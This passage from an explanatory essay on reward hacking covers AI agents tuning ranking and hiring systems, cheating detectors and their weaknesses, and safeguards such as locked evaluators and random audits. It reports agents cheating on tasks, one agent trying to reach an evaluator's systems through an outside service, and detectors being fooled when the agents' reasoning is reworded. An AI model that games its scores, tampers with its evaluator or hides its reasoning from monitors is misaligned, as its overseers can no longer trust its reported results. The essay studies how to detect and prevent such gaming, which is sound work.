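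The log records how each run reached its result. The agent had instructions to tune one particular method and not combine it with others, but also to try "combining previous near-misses" if it ran out of ideas. All three runs drifted from the original task. Run 2 did best after drifting a long way, to ranking forecasters by recent accuracy and correcting for their recent bias, while Run 3 stayed closest to the instructions and did worst. An owner who treated drift as a sign of gaming would have rejected the best method.

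Shin also scored some intermediate versions on the later data. Without the bias correction, run 2's advantage over the simple average shrinks from 19% to 1%. Late in run 3, the agent added a blend with another method, which lowered the error on the search data but raised it on the later data. The log made it possible to trace the increase to that step. A researcher who used this finding to choose a new method would need fresh data to test it, because the later quarters would already have influenced the choice.

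### Automated detectors

Software can do some of the work of reading agents' records. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small detector on 7,114 records of AI agents doing command-line tasks. The agent had cheated in 2,386 of them. The detector turns each record into 128 numbers, then uses a simple formula to convert them into a probability of cheating. Training took 15 hours on a laptop.

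The test used 690 records from tasks that the detector had not seen. When a cheating record was paired with a non-cheating one, the detector gave the cheating record the higher probability of cheating 94.7% of the time. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the non-cheating records, it caught 83% of the cheating ones. On a slightly easier subset of the same records, it caught 91% at that false-alarm rate, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4. Belenky and colleagues estimate that the small detector costs about a ten-thousandth as much per record, but they did not measure this.

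The detector relies heavily on what agents write about their own work:

| What the detector reads | Cheats caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Actions and written reasoning | 83% |
| Actions only, after training on both | 9% |
| Actions only, after training on actions only | 23% |

When another model reworded the reasoning in 30 records of cheating that the detector had caught, the detector missed seven of them. Larger language models used as detectors also depend on the reasoning, but less. In the original tests of this collection, they caught 62% of cheats with the reasoning and 44% without it. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), frontier models' visible reasoning is becoming weaker evidence of what they are doing.

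The false-alarm rate matters more when cheating is rare. If 11 of Meta's 1,097 candidates had been exploits, a detector with these rates would have caught nine of them and raised about 54 false alarms, so one in seven flagged candidates would have been an exploit. That is still much better than reading everything, but nine is probably an overestimate. The agents in the collection cheated because their instructions told them to, and only three models produced the records. The cheats that the detector caught often involved searching for the files that check the answer, which an agent does not do when it reduces a batch size.

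Counts from such detectors are also easy to misread. AISI adjusted its cheating detector several times to reduce false alarms, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the detector may miss cases. When a configuration error had made one evaluation impossible to solve, the agent ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems, and set off an ordinary security alert.

### Online tests of many changes at once

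An online test would expose a change that improves only the offline score, but few changes get their own test. Meta tested the final model with its accumulated changes, and searches rose by 0.23%, give or take 0.15 percentage points. If all 325 accepted changes went into that model and contributed equally, each raised searches by about 0.0007%.

Noise in an A/B test shrinks with the square root of the traffic. To detect an effect 325 times smaller with the same confidence, Meta would need 325², or about 106,000, times as much traffic. The test ran for about a week, so at the same rate a test of one average change would take about 2,000 years. If ten equally good changes had produced the whole gain, testing each one would still require 100 times the traffic, which would take about two years.

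A gamed change can therefore go unnoticed in a bundle that helps overall. If one change lowered searches by 0.02% and the others raised them by 0.25%, the test would show the same gain of 0.23%. Detecting the bad change alone would take about 130 times as much traffic. An engineer could remove it and rescore the model offline within hours, but that would rely on the metric in doubt.

One advantage of testing a bundle is that it can detect small harms that add up. If each of 325 changes slows a page by 0.01%, a test of a single change won't detect the slowdown, but together they slow the page by more than 3%. Meta's test did show that pages had become slower. The company can then reject the whole bundle or accept the slowdown, even if it can't tell which changes caused it.

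Some harms appear only after an ordinary test has ended. A company can catch these by keeping a random group of users on the old system for months. Such comparisons took up to two years to reveal the delayed drop in activity after Facebook removed its penalties for clickbait. An agent loop running at the pace of Meta's search agents would complete about 26,000 more trials in that time, many of them building on the change that did the harm.

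### Hiring, where the answer comes last

Almost every check is weaker in hiring than in advertising or ranking. An employer can rerun its screener on the same résumés or test it on past applications that the agent has not seen, but past applications mostly record what recruiters decided, not how well people worked. The employer learns how well people perform only months later, and only for those it hired.

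Looking only at those hired also makes a failing score harder to recognise. In the earlier example, uneven use of chatbots lowers the correlation between score and ability from 0.80 to 0.62 across the whole pool. If the employer hires the top-scoring tenth of applicants, the correlation among those hired falls from about 0.48 to about 0.31. Both figures are lower than in the whole pool, as is usual among people selected for high scores.

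An employer that measured performance perfectly would need records for about 390 people hired before the chatbots arrived and 390 hired afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level. One that relied on supervisors' ratings would need more. The recruitment company that tested AI interviews made thousands of job offers, so a firm of that size could collect the records within a year or two, but an employer that hires one bookkeeper a year could never collect enough.

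At a hundred trials a night, the agent could test 36,500 versions of the screener before a new bookkeeper's first annual review. Interviews might give an earlier warning, if applicants' scores keep rising but the people invited do no better in their interviews. This would reveal the problem among applicants who were interviewed, but it would miss the good bookkeepers whom the screener had begun to reject for their plain résumés.

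## What makes a proxy harder to game?

An employer would do better with a score that is harder to game from the start, because by the time it learns that its screener has failed, the good bookkeepers it rejected have found other jobs. Every way of getting such a score lowers average performance or takes more data or more of people's time. Much of the evidence comes from simulations and chatbots, not from hiring or ranking systems.

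### Training that expects the proxy to be wrong

*Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking relative to a *reference policy*, the existing way of doing the job, such as the current ranking model. A proxy is reasonable if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did. This definition is stricter than the usual one, so a feed that raises watch time a lot and satisfaction a little does not count as reward hacking.

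The correlation doesn't measure how the proxy performs in situations that the reference policy never produces, and an optimiser often finds ways to exploit the proxy there. The paper's remedy is to penalise behaviour that used to be rare, using the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. This is the new frequency of each behaviour divided by the old one, averaged over what the new system does, minus 1. The chatbot described earlier behaves as before except for one answer in a thousand, which the reward model wrongly scores at a million. If the original chatbot gave that answer once in a billion times, the KL divergence is only about 0.013, but the χ² divergence is about 1,000.

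The penalty compares the situations that the two systems reach as well as what they do at each step. An insulin controller that gives slightly too little insulin every time looks almost unchanged step by step, while the patient's blood sugar drifts far out of the healthy range. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the cost of treatment and the true reward was the patient's health. The reference policy scored −72.6, training on the proxy alone scored −599, and training with the penalty scored −47.6. Training on the true reward did only slightly better, at −43.4. However, the researchers used the true reward to choose the penalty's strength, which an owner normally could not do.

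Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every possible true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They train the system to do as well as possible under the worst of them, which means maximising

worst-case gain = r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

Here *p* is the gain in the proxy over the reference policy, and both *p* and the gain in true reward are in standard deviations. The first term is the part of the true reward that the proxy captures. The second assumes that the rest of the true reward is as low as possible wherever the new system goes more often than the reference policy. With *r* = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the worst case for the true reward is a gain of 0.8 if χ² is 1, a gain of 0.2 if χ² is 2, and a loss of 0.4 if χ² is 5.

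Liu and colleagues tested this on the same five simulations that *Correlated Proxies* used. The next table compares the two methods, and higher numbers are better throughout. The reference policy scores zero on the worst-case scale.

| Simulation | True reward: reference | True reward: χ² penalty | True reward: robust method | Worst case: χ² penalty | Worst case: robust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
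| Road traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Epidemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Blood sugar (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

In the traffic, tomato and chatbot simulations, the robust method's gain over the reference policy was between a quarter and just over a third smaller than the older method's. Both methods use a second network to estimate how the system's behaviour has shifted. The robust method scored higher in the epidemic and blood sugar simulations, mostly because Liu and colleagues trained this network for longer. With the same extra training, the older method scored −11.1 in the epidemic simulation and −48.3 in the blood sugar one, almost matching the robust method.

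The worst cases are much better than before, but all are still below zero. Keeping the reference policy would have scored higher on the quantity the method maximises, so the training did not find the best solution. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features guaranteed small gains in the traffic and epidemic simulations. Those guaranteed gains became small losses when the true reward could include features missing from the proxy.

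The method also depends heavily on the assumed value of *r*. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in each of four simulations, and the system did worse than the reference policy in 23 of the 36 cases. They selected values by the worst-case score, which requires no knowledge of the true reward, and the selected values all beat the reference policy. An owner could instead estimate *r* from a sample of cases with known outcomes, but if 100 cases gave a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval would still be about 0.34 to 0.63.

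A ranking team has the long log of past behaviour that both methods need. But a penalty on unfamiliar behaviour would discourage the novel designs that companies want from their agents. It also would not stop a trick like RecEvolve's smaller batch, which changed the scoring but not the system's behaviour.

### Several measures in place of one

If evaluators make different mistakes, averaging their scores cancels some of the errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much this helps. When J evaluators have errors of the same size and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as good as that of

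J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models acting as judges, which makes the nine worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

The gain could be just as small in hiring, because Kim and colleagues found that language models' errors are strongly correlated there too. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.65, averaging 20 models would help only as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones. However, measured correlations can overstate the true ones. Afrin and Shihab prove that random mistakes in the standard used to judge the evaluators look exactly like an error that all the evaluators share.

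They also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the evaluators' scores alone. If every model overrates text copied from the job posting, résumés containing that text will get similarly inflated scores, and an employer who treats agreement as a sign of reliability will trust those scores most. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as a supervised test.

Optimisation makes shared errors matter more because it favours answers that exploit them. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that training can push a chatbot towards unusual answers that all the reward models misjudge in the same way. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that, with n unbiased proxies, the result approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√n, so using four times as many proxies roughly halves the upper bound on the shortfall. Shared errors limit how much adding proxies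 can help.

Experiments mostly find that several reward models are harder to game than one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that using the models' lowest score, or subtracting a penalty when they disagreed, stopped quality from falling when a program picked the best of many answers. Averaging the scores did not prevent this decline when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent it.

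Afrin and Shihab had five evaluators choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Averaging the five evaluators' scores led to a correct choice for 10% of the problems, about 2.8 percentage points more than single evaluators achieved (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). But the 32 answers included a correct one for 37% of the problems. No more sophisticated way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average, though the test was too small to rule out modest differences.

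When a score adds together measures of different things, an agent can raise one at the expense of another. If a feed's score is clicks plus satisfaction, a change that adds 5 points for clicks and removes 3 for satisfaction raises the score. Scoring by the lower of the two measures prevents that trade, but an agent can still game each measure separately, for example by rewording a résumé to raise its score and memorising answers to raise a test score.

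### When important work goes unmeasured

Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect what the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how strong a bonus should be when an employer can measure only one of two tasks. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus for each unit of measured work is

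B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of an extra unit of measured work, and B₂ is the value of an extra unit of unmeasured work. The fraction is how much unmeasured work the teacher drops for each extra unit of measured work. If both kinds are worth 1 per unit and the teacher drops a quarter of a unit, the best bonus is 0.75. If the teacher drops a full unit, the best bonus is zero, even with perfect measurement. Noise in the measurement lowers the best bonus further for teachers who dislike risk.

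The theory could explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research showing that when individual sales performance was hard to measure, electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff instead of using independent representatives. But the argument for a fixed wage assumes that people do some useful work without a bonus.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the argument to AI. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but can't easily reward it for making room for other drivers. Rewarding only the quick, safe arrival may make the car worse at making room.

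It is less obvious how to weaken an AI system's incentive. Halving every score doesn't change what a program does if it pursues only its score, because the best option stays the best. The owner has to stop the optimisation earlier or penalise departures from existing behaviour, as the training methods above do. Agents built on language models may be more like Holmstrom and Milgrom's workers. In one research loop described earlier, the agents did their most useful work after their score reached its maximum, though only a few runs support this.

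Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove within a similar model that an AI agent will always put too little effort into unmeasured quality. This follows almost directly from their assumptions that the score partly drives the agent's behaviour and that its effort is limited. Their point about tools is more informative. Five tools can interact in 10 pairs and 50 tools in 1,225, so an owner who adds a fixed number of checks for each new tool will cover a shrinking share of what can go wrong.

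### Limits on the loop

Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat restrictions as a substitute for incentives. A firm should limit employees' other activities more tightly when their work for the firm is harder to measure. Similarly, an owner who cannot design a good score for an agent can limit what the agent may change.

| Limit | What supports it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator that the agent cannot edit | Experiments, though they changed several things at once | The agent cannot repair a faulty evaluator |
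| A cap on trials between fresh evaluations | Theory and simulation; the size of the cap is a judgement | New data or live traffic |
| Human approval of any change to the objective | Engineering judgement, based on companies' experience | Delay at a few decisions |

The best evidence is for locking the evaluator. In the data-science competitions described earlier, agents did much better when a separate program scored them on hidden answers than when they scored themselves, though the researchers also changed how the final entry was chosen. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will stop gaming the evaluator and start damaging it. They have no experiment to support this, but locking the evaluator takes so little effort that it is sensible anyway.

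Owners should lock everything that affects the score, including settings outside the scoring code. RecEvolve's owners could have let the agent choose any batch size for training but always scored the model against the same set of competing items. The smaller batch would then not have falsely raised the score, and the agent could still have used batch size to speed up training.

Afrin and Shihab provide the theoretical basis for capping the number of trials. If the evaluator's errors have light tails and a standard deviation of *s*, the top-scoring of K candidates will be overrated on average by at most *s*√(2 ln K), apart from any error that affects all candidates equally. This limit is 3.7*s* for 1,000 candidates and 3.0*s* for 100, so cutting the number of trials by 90% lowers it by less than 20%.

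A cap on trials is more useful against an agent that learns from its scores. The formula then holds only if later candidates are no more prone to error than earlier ones. An agent that has found a flaw breaks this condition, because its next hundred candidates may all exploit it. Evaluating on fresh data gives the owner a chance to notice the flaw before the agent builds further on it, provided the fresh data does not share it. I know of no experiment that establishes how many trials to allow, but a reasonable cap depends on how much fresh data the owner can obtain.

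Human approval of the objective hasn't been tested in a controlled experiment either. The argument for it is that engineers, not agents, recognised the bad objectives at Meta and Amazon. It also takes little time, because one approval can cover many changes. Meta's search agents tried more than a thousand in a month under a single objective. However, people can be wrong about objectives too. YouTube's agent found reward settings that its engineers had failed to find in months, so a reviewer should be willing to test an unfamiliar proposal on live users before rejecting it.

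### Making applicants show the work

A hiring score is hard to game when the easiest way to raise it is to become better at the job. A *work sample* comes close to this. For example, an employer might give each applicant a messy ledger and an hour to find the errors in it. Rewording a résumé doesn't help an applicant find the errors, but using an AI agent might, so somebody has to supervise the test.

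Supervising 400 applicants one at a time would take 400 hours. Most employers would test only those with the highest résumé scores, so the résumé score would still determine who gets tested. An employer who relied only on the test would still be using a proxy, though a better one, because an hour can't reveal some qualities, such as whether someone still checks the figures carefully in December.

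An employer can limit the work of checking claimed facts by waiting until it has a shortlist and then asking the issuing body about each qualification. Applicants who expect this check have less reason to invent qualifications. However, the check doesn't address how applicants word their applications, and in Pappalardo's experiment, removing unsupported claims was not enough to restore the original shortlist.

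### Interviewing some low scorers at random

None of these checks helps a good bookkeeper whom the screener has already rejected. An employer can find out how often the screener rejects good applicants by interviewing some low scorers chosen at random. Applicants cannot improve their chances in a random draw by rewriting their résumés.

Suppose 4,000 people apply to an employer, which interviews the 400 with the highest scores and 200 chosen at random from the other 3,600. The interviewers don't know which group each applicant came from, and they judge 20 of the 200 to be suitable. The estimated miss rate, the share of low scorers who are suitable, is therefore 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 15%.

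A miss rate of 10% implies that about 360 of the 3,600 low scorers are suitable. If 160 of the top 400 are suitable, selecting by score excludes 360 of 520 suitable applicants, or 69%. The score is still useful, since a high scorer is four times as likely to be suitable as a low scorer. If the employer repeats the exercise a year later and finds 36 suitable people among 200 low scorers, or 18%, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The score may be getting less accurate, or the applicants may have improved, and comparing the result with that year's high scorers would help to tell which.

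The main drawback is the 100 hours needed for 200 half-hour interviews, most of them with people the employer won't hire. The exploring algorithm that Li and colleagues tested would probably waste fewer interviews, because it picks unusual applicants who might do well. But random selection makes the miss rate simpler to estimate, since every low scorer has the same chance of an interview. Both methods rely on the interviewers' judgement, so the employer still has to hire some of these people to learn how well they work.

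Small employers can't learn much this way on their own. An employer that interviews ten low scorers and finds none suitable could still have a miss rate of up to 31%. A vendor could pool results from many employers that hire for similar jobs.

### Keeping the rule secret

If an employer doesn't tell applicants how the score works, they have to guess, which makes gaming harder at first. But Privacy International needed only free trial accounts to see how two platforms scored its test CVs, and a coaching firm could do the same.

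Outsiders can also work out a screening rule from the decisions it produces. Suppose that adding a certain phrase raises the chance of an interview from 20% to 30%. A firm that submitted about 300 résumés with the phrase and 300 without it would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An employer can change its rule periodically, but it needs new evidence that each new rule predicts good work.

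Secrecy also hurts applicants. A good bookkeeper with a clumsy résumé can't correct the screener's mistake without knowing the screener's criteria, and someone willing to learn a new skill can't tell which one would count. Once the criteria leak, applicants who pay for coaching gain an advantage over everyone else. Criteria known to only some applicants can therefore do more harm than published ones, because a boost distorts the ranking only when it is uneven.

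The employer can announce that it will test payroll and bank reconciliation, and keep secret only the ledger it will use. Preparing for that test makes applicants better bookkeepers, and if the ledger leaks, the employer can write another.
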